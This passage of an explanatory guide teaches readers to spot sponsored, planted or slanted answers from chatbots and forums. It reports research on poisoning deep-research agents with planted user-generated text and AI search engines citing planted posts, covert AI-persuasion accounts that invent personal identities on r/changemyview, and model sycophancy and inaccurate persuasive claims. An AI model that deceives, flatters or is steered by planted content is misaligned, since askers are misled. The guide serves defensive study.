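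Uneven treatment of the products is a more useful sign. In the open persuasion group, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average than those of other books. Caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of unsponsored books. These remarks, along with flat descriptions of the alternatives, were more strongly associated with sponsored choices than praise was. The use of each technique was left to the models, so this doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices, but it suggests that readers should look at how an answer describes the rivals as well as how warmly it describes the favourite.

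The Vendor A reply fits this pattern. It gives Vendor A several specific merits, names no competitor, and mentions free tools only to call them risky. Its claim about speed in unnamed "independent tests" is also typical. In the book experiment, the models made plausible claims that couldn't be confirmed from the catalogue far more often than plainly false ones.

An answer can also mention a product when the question didn't call for one. The asker may have already chosen a different product, or may need only a few lines of code rather than a paid service. In code, the promotion can be as small as an unnecessary link. Tang and Shin also recommend watching for a sudden change of tone, like when a video turns to its sponsor.

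They also suggest that a mention of a new or little-known brand is more likely to be an ad, because models learn the popular names in training. This is reasonable, but famous companies buy advertising too, and a little-known product can be the right answer, especially for a specialized question. Treating obscurity as a warning would also add to the advantage popular brands already have in unpaid recommendations.

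Honest answers show most of these signs too. A person who sincerely believes Vendor A is best will write more about it and point out its rivals' faults. An operator can also make the signs weaker. When Salvi's models were told to conceal their intent, the difference in length fell from 67 words to 29, and flat descriptions of unsponsored books became nearly as rare as those of sponsored ones.

A rough calculation shows how little a reader's impression adds. In the chat placement group, a detection score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 37.6% imply that about 10% of people reported bias even though the descriptions were neutral. That can serve as an approximate false alarm rate, although sponsored books did come first in that group. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of the answers on a site contain sponsored steering, and that readers notice it as often as the participants did. The formula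 for detector flags then gives these results:

| What the reader notices | Chance of steering, if models persuade openly | Chance of steering, if they conceal it |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 5% | 5% |
| Senses bias | 11% | 7% |
| Senses no bias | 4% | 5% |

A reader who senses bias should therefore look further, but will usually be wrong to conclude that somebody paid for the answer. Failing to notice any bias is very weak evidence that nobody did.

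It is more useful to turn the answer into the kind of table that worked for Maier and colleagues. For the backup question, the rows could be Vendor A and two rivals the asker finds separately, with columns for monthly price, file server coverage, how long the service keeps deleted files, and whether the ransomware lock is on by default. The reply would fill most of Vendor A's row and leave both rivals' rows blank. The blanks show which facts the asker still needs before accepting that Vendor A is "the best choice", but they don't show that anyone paid for the recommendation.

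## Checking for planted posts by vendors and marketers

A vendor can plant posts that look like independent users' opinions, and so steer askers without controlling the AI assistants they use. These posts are deceptive because they hide the vendor's interest, whether or not a language model wrote them. A moderator therefore has to check the account, the timing and the rest of the thread as well as the wording.

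### Three documented cases

In 2024 a service called ReplyGuy offered to automate planted posts. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* reports that a customer entered a company name and web address. The service then suggested keywords, looked for matching conversations and posted replies mentioning the product from its own pool of accounts. Its examples promoted a text-to-voice product and a debt consolidation program. Reddit had banned most of the accounts that the founder used as examples. The examples show that the service could get promotional replies onto Reddit, but not how many customers it had. The promise that many replies would be well liked came from the seller.

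A case on the discussion forum for the Python programming language developed more slowly. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a member pointed out an answer that ChatGPT had apparently written and warned that people could use such answers to build trust on the forum and post spam later. According to a later update in the thread, moderators permanently banned the user who posted the answer. The user had gone on to copy other people's old Stack Overflow questions, reword them and add a link to a spammy site.

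The promotional links were therefore in copied questions, not in AI-written answers. The moderators inferred from the links that the user was promoting the site, which is the obvious explanation. They also suspected that a model had reworded the questions. The order of events fits the earlier warning, but nobody showed that the first answer was meant to earn trust for the links.

The most serious case is from r/Biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs. In late May 2026, its moderators stopped accepting separate posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, injectable compounds that include approved medicines and substances never formally tested in people. They blamed companies that sell these products. "Companies are using us for AEO," they wrote in a post quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. AEO, or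 answer engine optimization, is marketing that tries to get a product named or cited in AI-generated answers.

PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) describes planted posts that the moderators said they had seen. In the simplest version, a brand's account or a paid commenter recommends a product in the comments. One moderator was fairly relaxed about this. In the more elaborate version, someone posts a vague question that everybody has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. Real members fill the thread with replies, and accounts run for a brand add comments that mention it.

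A moderator told 404 Media about a thread in which someone asked for advice on high cholesterol and included screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. Once the thread had comments, the poster edited in a link to the app, saying people kept asking about it. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that the moderators removed the thread because they believed the app's makers had created it. The moderator also said that bots had written some of the comments.

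The edited link is a fact about the thread, but the involvement of the makers and bots comes from the moderator's account. The moderators inferred that agencies study which threads AI systems tend to use, but they couldn't observe those agencies. Such services do exist. RedRover, for example, advertises "an army of agents" that publishes blog content and Reddit posts to get clients cited by AI, though this doesn't show that any peptide company hired such a service.

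The moderators now confine both subjects to weekly group threads, so they do not have to decide which posters are honest. The rule inconveniences members with genuine questions, and it does not affect older threads, which AI systems can still retrieve.

### Posts written for AI assistants

ReplyGuy's main attraction was that a Reddit post could appear in Google's results for years. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that brands are now also planting content on Reddit to get mentioned by ChatGPT and Gemini. Reddit says its own AI catches 25,000 spammy posts a day, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*.

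People used to see a planted comment only if they opened the thread and scrolled down to it, but an AI assistant can now repeat it to someone who has never visited Reddit. The same comment can also influence answers to many differently worded questions, so a post that few people read on the site may still be worth paying for.

Answer engine optimization can be honest. For example, a backup company might publish a clear price list on its own site, partly so that chatbots will quote the right price. A planted post is deceptive because the vendor poses as a customer.

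### What 13 added words did in a simulation

The most detailed measurements come from *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech. They tested three openly available systems that run many web searches and then write a report with citations. The 176 test questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps and cancelling a subscription.

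Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the systems retrieved led to user-generated content, which is text that any member of the public can add to a site. More than half of these addresses were on Reddit. The same pages often came up for different questions on a topic, so one planted post could affect many reports. The researchers deliberately chose topics where people rely on forum advice and manipulation could be profitable, so the share of user-generated content is probably lower for questions in general.

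For each system and topic, the team picked the user-generated page that the system retrieved most often. Whenever that page came up in a search, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short excerpt that the system received. They posted nothing on the real web. The chance that a report mentions the invented product is

P(page retrieved) × P(product mentioned, given that the page was retrieved)

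| System | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Mentioned the product, of those runs | Mentioned the product, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The widely quoted range of 38–51%, shown in the middle column of percentages, applies only to runs in which the system had retrieved the altered page. The paper's abstract wrongly describes it as the share of reports that cited the planted text. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned the nonexistent product, which is still a large effect for one planted sentence.

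In one example, the added sentence recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. The resulting report listed real restaurants but also described the invented one as "highly recommended", so a reader would assume that several people had praised it.

The effect varied a good deal by topic. When the systems retrieved the altered page, they mentioned an invented alternative to a roadside assistance company in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that the models treated an unknown currency as less credible. On two topics about supplements, the systems hardly ever retrieved the altered pages, so the added text could almost never affect the reports.

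After the r/Biohackers moderators reported real attempts at manipulation, the team ran a larger test with 460 questions about supplements and similar substances. The system retrieved altered text in 99 runs and recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 reports (10%). The rate was lower than in the smaller test mostly because the questions were more varied, so any one search was less likely to find an altered page. It is still alarming because a reader might inject the compound.

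### Limits of the simulation

The main test assumed that the planted words would appear in the search excerpt, which is only about 25 words long, but in practice the excerpt might come from a different comment. The researchers therefore ran another test in which they gave the systems full Reddit threads and added about 130 words to the very end of up to three threads per topic. Although the planted text came last and made up less than 4% of what the systems retrieved, 18–31% of all reports mentioned the product.

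Neither test accounted for moderation. If moderators had removed half of the planted comments before any system could fetch them, the 30.7% for Co-STORM would fall to about 15%. The reports were also written with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't fully test commercial systems without planting false recommendations on the live web, so they could only count what those systems cited. User-generated pages supplied 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (three of 748) in reports from OpenAI's Deep Research. Gemini's users therefore seem more exposed to planted posts, although a system can also use a page without citing it.

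### Defences that the researchers tried

The most reliable defence was to block sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Quora altogether. The researchers warn that this makes reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. Another language model assigned the scores, so they may not reflect that the reports no longer contained much first-hand experience.

The team also tested three ways to detect planted text by measuring how predictable its wording is, including the detector Binoculars. Given one altered excerpt and one ordinary one, the best method would pick out the altered one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The planted text was more predictable than real users' comments, so a filter designed to remove garbled, unnatural text would tend to remove real comments and keep the advertising.

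Checking the finished reports didn't work either. An altered report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than two clean reports on the same topic usually were to each other. This comparison is lenient because the two clean reports answered different questions. An asker also has no clean version to compare a report with.

The researchers estimated that using a language model to screen only the user-generated pages for manipulation would increase a system's model calls by 7–11%, but they didn't measure how well a model could screen each source. The increase seems acceptable if screening works, though it could also discard honest comments that praise a product.

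### A test with real posts about made-up topics

For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published posts on the live web but limited them to harmless subjects. In April 2026 they put 27 articles on nine publishing platforms, including Medium, YouTube and several Chinese sites, but not Reddit. The articles covered an invented concept, an opinion about a technology debate and an invented product. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers so the team could recognize its claims in an answer. The researchers then asked ten AI search engines about the three topics every day for a week.

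| Topic | Engines that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a distinctive claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages count only answers from engines that cited a post on that topic, starting the day each engine first cited one. Of all 1,004 answers collected during the week, 17.5% cited a post and 7.5% repeated a distinctive claim.

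DeepSeek cited nothing on any topic, and Qwen ignored the invented concept. ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Kimi and Yuanbao cited only posts about the concept. An invented concept is the easiest case because an engine that has to define it can find no other pages about it. The weaker results for the opinion suggest that existing discussion reduces the effect, although the topics also differed in other ways.

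The team repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including products, places and food. One topic got no response from any engine, and the most successful topic reached eight of the ten engines. Where the team published also mattered. In a separate experiment, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week.

The researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but some engines still cited them during the next four days. An assistant may therefore repeat a planted post several days after a moderator deletes it. If a citation leads to a missing page, the asker has good reason to look for another source, though pages also disappear for innocent reasons.

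Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a fabricated research topic. Within 28 minutes the firm had published 13 posts on five platforms. An hour later, the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. The price is too low to be an obstacle, though a single purchase can't show how often such services succeed.

It is still unknown how often a planted Reddit comment gets a real product into ChatGPT's answer to an ordinary shopping question, which is the case that matters most to the r/Biohackers moderators. Neither of these two studies tested it. The Cornell Tech team tested planted comments on competitive questions in simulated searches, while Liu and colleagues tested live engines mostly on subjects nobody else had written about.

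### Checking the account that posted

Moderators often start by checking an account's age and any gaps in its activity. A week-old account that recommends a product could belong to a marketer, and so could a ten-year-old account that was silent for six years and now discusses only mattresses, since people sell old accounts. Neither pattern is proof, because people also open new accounts to discuss medical problems privately, and someone may come back after six years because their mattress has worn out.

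An account's long, varied posting history isn't much reassurance either. The r/Biohackers moderators described "warmed up" accounts, which post on unrelated subjects before they promote anything. The firm that Liu and colleagues hired also used accounts with earlier posts.

Repeated mentions of one product are more informative, and they can be counted. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. (Astroturfing means faking support from ordinary people.) Vijeh scored the 987 accounts with at least ten comments by how often they named a brand, giving more weight to those that kept naming the same one. The top-scoring 5% of these accounts wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where someone asked what to buy.

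To see whether this was unusual, Vijeh shuffled the authors' names among the mentions 1,000 times. The same accounts would have written about 7.9% of the mentions by chance. For one brand the difference was much larger, 31% compared with 8%.

Vijeh then looked at everything these accounts had posted on Reddit. Their histories typically went back 4.5 years and covered 66 subreddits, much like those of a comparison group. The accounts could belong to genuine knife enthusiasts or to marketers who had prepared them well. Vijeh points out that every warning sign in the analysis also fits a devoted fan or an employee posting in their own time.

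The overall excess is also small. With 1,471 brand mentions in the buying threads, the difference between 11.3% and 7.9% is about 50 mentions, or one in 29. Even if a vendor had paid for all 50, most of the recommendations would have come from other sources. However, the analysis would miss accounts with fewer than ten comments, which a cheap campaign might well use.

For a single account, a moderator can read the comments about the product and check whether any include a complaint, a comparison or a question that the product doesn't answer. Enthusiasts often have strong views about which models disappointed them. This check can still wrongly flag someone who uses only one backup service and likes it.

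A poster can turn an ordinary post into an advertisement by adding a link after people have voted for it, so it's worth checking when links were added. On Stack Exchange, anyone can see this in the post's edit history. On Reddit, readers can't see the earlier version, but older comments may show what the post used to say. If the poster says that people kept asking for the link, readers can check whether anyone did. But an honest poster who adds a link because three people asked for it will look the same as the person in the cholesterol thread, especially if a marketer's other accounts wrote the requests there.

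Coordinated replies are probably the strongest sign of planted posts available to an outsider, because a campaign can't easily hide that its accounts keep appearing together. Moderators can look for accounts that repeatedly answer one another, near-identical text on several sites, and groups of posts published within minutes. The 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought fit the last pattern, but the researchers note that nobody knows how often these signs would lead moderators to accuse innocent people.

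Fans can also arrive together after someone shares a thread in a brand's own subreddit. AI-written answers cause false alarms too. People who paste the same question into the same chatbot may post similar wording and recommend the same vendor, even if they don't know one another and have no connection with the company.

A stated affiliation is the sign that is easiest to spot and misuse. An employee who writes "I work for Vendor A" has disclosed their interest, so the post isn't planted, and it may contain the best technical information in the thread. Members who automatically vote down such answers give employees a reason to hide their affiliation next time.

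When the signs are unclear, a neutral question works better than an accusation. One member of the Python forum suggested asking whether the poster had written a piece of code or copied it. Another admitted wrongly accusing someone on Stack Overflow of using AI. For the Vendor A reply, a moderator could ask whether the poster has any connection with the company and how the office's last test restore went. A real customer may mention an awkward detail, such as a restore that needed a second attempt. A marketer could invent such a detail, and a busy customer may never reply, so the answer helps only if it contains something others can check.

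### Why a short recommendation is so hard to judge

Most of these checks need a posting history or several posts to compare. A planted recommendation can be one sentence long, and an honest one often just names a restaurant and says the food is good. Zhang told 404 Media that it is "hard to distinguish between the poisoned text and an actual user's text", and that moderators can't reasonably forbid people to recommend restaurants.

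The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* quotes a comment from a skincare subreddit that shows why planted posts are hard to identify. Someone had asked about a particular spray. The commenter apologized for not having tried that brand, then said they had been using a similar one and really liked it. The admission makes the comment sound honest, and a helpful stranger could easily have written it. Readers can't tell from the wording whether a brand was involved.

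Looking for false statements may not expose a planted comment, since it can be an accurate description of a good product. An asker can still avoid giving one comment too much weight by taking from it only the name of a product to look into.

Checking the original comments matters most when a chatbot has summarized them. If a chatbot calls Vendor A "highly recommended" and cites a Reddit thread, the asker can open the thread and count the people who recommended it. Eight owners who describe different problems and restores are worth listening to. If the praise is one sentence from one account, the chatbot has made a single stranger's opinion sound like the opinion of many people.

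## Checking whether an answer argues for a chosen conclusion

An answer can steer an asker toward an opinion as well as a product. Someone who asks whether their town should replace its traffic lights with a roundabout may get an answer that argues for only one side. Whoever posted the answer may have told the model which side to take, or the model may have echoed a view in the question.

### How an answer can push a conclusion

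The easiest way for an answer to favor a conclusion is to accept the premise of the question. If someone asks why roundabouts cause so many crashes, a list of reasons implies that they do.

An answer can also draw its evidence from one side, even if every fact in it is true.

Some answers present a disputed matter as settled, with phrases such as "the research is clear". They may also treat a question of values as a question of fact. For example, traffic data can show how long drivers wait, but not how much a town should pay to shorten the wait.

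Other answers describe experience that a language model can't have, as the Vendor A reply did with its story about "our own office". An answer about roundabouts might include the phrase "in my years as a traffic engineer".

### Agreeing with the asker

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it in three ways:

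- how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects
- how often it repeats the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology
- how often it goes too far in protecting the user's self-image

A mild challenge can change a model's answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models changed their answer 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Those were older models, so the rate may be quite different now. Some changes may also have corrected wrong answers, so the first measure in the list counts only changes from right to wrong.

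One cause seems to be training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature* reporting that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, so a friendly tone is not a sign that an answer is reliable. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) cites research in which leading models endorsed users' actions substantially more often than people did.

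Measured sycophancy depends on how researchers ask, so no single rate would describe current models well. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, it changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. Trying to remove sycophancy also has a downside, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that models should still be able to change their answers for good reasons.

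A forum poster may have objected when a chatbot's first reply contradicted their view, then pasted only the second reply, which agreed with them.

### The r/changemyview experiment

Sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it, but researchers linked to the University of Zurich deliberately tried to change people's opinions on r/changemyview, a subreddit of almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to challenge it, and they award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

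Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies there without disclosing it. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked:

1. A model selected posts that it could answer without knowing about anything after 2023.
2. The software randomly assigned each post to one of three methods.
3. For the personalized method, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
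4. The system generated 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the winner in a knockout tournament.
5. A semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least 10 minutes.

A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content. But 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the profiling prompt falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

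The accounts also invented personal histories. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed 1,532 of the comments. A language model labelled 42.9% of them as claiming a personal identity and 64.7% as relying on personal experience. The researchers reviewed 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

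The draft gives these results:

| Replies | What the model used | Received a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | The post and the guessed profile | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community style | The post, after training on replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human replies | Not applicable | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The profiles made little difference, since the gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The released comments don't show which method produced each one, so readers can't tell how much the invented histories helped.

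The comparison with people makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because each AI-written reply was chosen over 15 others, while the human figure includes every direct reply, however casual. Comparing the models with active individual users is fairer, and the personalized replies still did about as well as those of the top 1–2% of these users.

The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered, all of which were later deleted. If none of those had led to a delta, and the three groups were about the same size, the overall rate would fall from 14.6% to about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. A delta shows only that a poster said their view had shifted, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

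According to the draft, no member raised a concern that AI had written the comments. But Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service before the researchers told the moderators about the study.

### Why the researchers didn't publish

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. They apologized for breaking the subreddit's rule against undisclosed AI but said the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that the team had switched from the values-based arguments it had planned to personalized ones without consulting the ethics commission. They filed a complaint and asked the university to discourage publication, arguing that it would encourage others to experiment on communities without consent.

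The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but initially defended publication, saying the project produced important insights and the risks were minimal. Its ethics committee had earlier given the team non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers.

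Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and later issued a "full and deeply felt apology". Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft after the public link stopped working (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

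### Persuasion and accuracy

The Zurich draft doesn't report whether the winning arguments were true, but larger experiments with volunteers did measure accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

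A model told to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised the shift to 10.6 points. The same instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The total number of claims mattered more, and models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong.

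*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

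People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship). An asker's feeling that an answer is honest is therefore very weak evidence that it is.

Among people the team contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but people may act on an answer before its effect fades.

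A forum answer is also less persuasive than a chat. In the 2025 study, talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points, or 41%, more than reading one 200-word message from it, so the message alone moved them by about 7 points. That figure is probably a better guide to how much a forum answer sways its readers.

Hidden persuasion also depends on the subject coming up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in everyday life. For one group, it argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic arose naturally. That group's support moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people in the group never encountered the argument. Forum readers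 are more likely to encounter one because they have chosen a thread on the subject.

### When a firm answer is right

The same abilities can correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with a shift of 0.36 from their own openly persuasive chat.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. The table compares GPT-4o's results in two of the experiments, one with ordinary persuasion instructions and one with an added instruction to use only accurate arguments.

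| Instruction | Side argued | Change in belief, 0–100 scale | Clearly false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | For the conspiracy | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Persuade | Against it | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Persuade accurately | For the conspiracy | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Persuade accurately | Against it | −11.0 | 4.0% |

Instructing the model to be accurate only slightly reduced the effect of its arguments against the conspiracy theories, but it removed most of the effect of its arguments for them. Still, a model making mostly accurate statements moved people 4.6 points toward theories that were nearly all false. Checking each statement separately would miss most of this danger, because it comes from one-sided evidence.

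The choice of model also matters, as GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people who had been misled were less convinced than they had been at the start.

A firm conclusion isn't in itself a reason to distrust an answer. If someone asks whether the Moon landings were faked, an answer that gives both sides equal space misrepresents the evidence.

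A good answer gives the strongest evidence against its conclusion and explains why that evidence isn't enough to change it. A polite concession doesn't meet this standard, since 72.6% of the Zurich comments contained some agreement with or acknowledgement of the other person's view. The reader can check whether the concession affects the advice. For example, "Roundabouts don't suit every site" is useful only if the answer says which sites they don't suit and whether this is one of them.

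It's better to check the sources for the two or three claims that the conclusion depends on than to judge an answer by how many facts it gives, because the number of facts strongly sways people. If an answer says that experts agree, a quick search for specialists who disagree, and for their evidence, will show whether the matter is settled.

It helps to judge an answer without its personal stories. If the case for the roundabout fails without the "traffic engineer" story, the reader has little to rely on. Honest people also argue from experience, so a personal story doesn't prove manipulation.

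### Asking the question both ways

An asker can test how far a chatbot's answer depends on the asker's apparent opinion by stating opposite views in two new conversations. For the roundabout, the prompts could be:

- "I think our town should replace the traffic lights at its main junction with a roundabout. Am I right?"
- "I think our town should keep the traffic lights at its main junction and not build a roundabout. Am I right?"

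Asking "why should we build a roundabout?" wouldn't work as well, because it requests arguments for one side, and a model that gives them is only following instructions.

The next step is to split both answers into separate factual claims and mark where each claim appears. In this invented example, the first answer recommends the roundabout and the second recommends keeping the lights.

| Claim | Asker favours the roundabout | Asker favours the lights |
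|---|---|---|
| Roundabouts tend to have fewer serious crashes | Yes | Yes |
| Building one costs more at first than keeping the lights | Yes | Yes |
| A roundabout keeps working in a power cut | Yes | No |
| The town would save on signal maintenance | Yes | No |
| Drivers wait less at quiet times | Yes | No |
| Blind pedestrians may find it harder to cross | No | Yes |
| Heavy traffic on one road can hold up the others | No | Yes |
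| A roundabout may need more land | No | Yes |

If a claims appear only in the first answer, b only in the second and c in both, the share that appears in only one answer is

(a + b) / (a + b + c)

Here that is (3 + 3) / (3 + 3 + 2), or 75%. The reversed recommendation is more serious because it suggests that the chatbot followed the asker's opinion. Neither recommendation is very useful, but the combined list is. If a forum answer contains only the claims from the first column, the asker can raise three specific questions in the comments.

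Two answers to the same prompt will also differ, so the asker should repeat one version of the prompt in another new conversation. If 40% of the claims in the two answers to that version appear in only one of them, the opposite wording accounts for at most 35 points of the 75% in the example. This comparison is only rough because there are so few claims.

When the evidence is one-sided, both versions should reach the same conclusion and share most of their facts. For example, a model passes the test if it explains to both a believer and a sceptic that the Moon landings happened. But a model could also reach the same conclusion both times because it has a slant that doesn't depend on what the user says. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Comparing models from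 different companies may reveal such a slant, unless they share it.

As with the checks for vendor preference, the result applies only to the asker's own chatbot. Even a model that passes easily could have written a one-sided answer if the poster told it to argue for roundabouts.

The count gives every claim equal weight and doesn't show which are true. In the example, if the site is too small for a roundabout, the other seven claims hardly matter.

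## Testing an answer against primary documents

An asker can often check an answer against primary documents, the original records of the facts. This takes far longer than reading the answer, and some claims have no such record. Citations in the answer can shorten the search, but recent audits found that many such citations don't support the claims beside them.

### The procedure

1. Split the answer into single claims.
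2. Sort them into claims with a primary document, claims that only the vendor documents, reports of experience, and claims that nobody can check as written.
3. Open the original record, not a summary of it.
4. Check that the record applies to the right version, plan and date.
5. Check that its wording supports the whole claim.
6. Look for alternatives and costs that the answer left out.

An answer must be split into separate claims because a sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system that matches claims in AI answers with evidence in research papers. Their criteria for claims also suit forum answers. A claim should make one point, keep the meaning of the original, make sense on its own, and be something that evidence can confirm or refute.

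Claims can be sorted by whether the vendor controls what they describe. A vendor sets its own prices, so its price list is enough to confirm what it charges. But its page about how well its product withstands an attack is only an interested party's opinion, because the vendor doesn't control that outcome.

The relevant passage may use different words from the answer. A manual might have a section on "retention of removed items" and never mention "deleted files". *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) advises human checkers to search a page for paraphrases of a claim's main terms. It also tells them to check earlier sentences and the end of the text for citations, since a claim's link isn't always next to it.

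*CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI research reports, requires the checker to keep every condition, date and qualification when judging whether a source supports a claim. A source that supports one part of a claim gives only partial support, and a result obtained under different conditions doesn't contradict the claim. The checker judges separately whether the cited page supports the claim and whether any other evidence does. An asker mostly cares whether the claim is true, but a moderator may also want to know whether the poster's citation supports it.

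### Eight claims about Vendor A

The reply about Vendor A contains eight claims that an asker could try to check. The findings below are as fictional as the product.

| Claim | Kind | What the asker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypts files before they leave the machines | Vendor only | The vendor's security guide describes this, but there is no outside audit | Supported, by the vendor alone |
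| Keeps deleted files for 90 days | Documented | The current manual gives 90 days for the Business plan and 30 for the Team plan | Contradicted for this plan |
| Locks every backup against ransomware | Vendor only | The manual describes a lock that expires after 14 days | Partly supported |
| Team plan costs $40 a month | Documented | The price is $40 with yearly payment and $48 with monthly payment | Partly supported |
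| Covers ten computers, including servers | Documented | The plan covers ten laptops or desktops, and each server costs $15 a month more | Partly supported |
| Restored 1 TB in under three hours in independent tests, twice as fast as competitors | Uncheckable as written | The reply names no test, and a search finds none | Not enough evidence |
| The poster's office switched and has lost no files | Experience | There is no public record | Not enough evidence |
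| The default settings give protection | Documented | The ransomware lock is off until someone turns it on | Contradicted |

The charge for servers matters most to this office because it raises the monthly cost to $55 with yearly payment, or $63 without, and the budget is $50. The default setting comes next, because the office has no IT person and the reply told them they needed to do nothing more.

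Checking the manual's version could easily change the verdict. If the Team plan kept deleted files for 90 days until last spring, an old manual would support the reply's claim even though it is no longer true. Search engines often return old copies, so the asker should look for a version number or date and check that it matches the product on sale now.

The table leaves out two sentences from the reply because they are judgements. The first, "Vendor A is the best choice", is a comparison, so the asker needs to check the same facts for two rivals and for any backup included in a subscription the office already pays for. The second warns that nobody is responsible when a free tool fails, which suggests that a paid one is safer. The asker can check this in Vendor A's terms of service. If they exclude liability for lost data, the office would bear the loss with Vendor A too.

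The asker should also look for costs that the reply doesn't mention, such as a higher price after the first year or a fee for restoring a large amount of data.

### How long it takes and where to start

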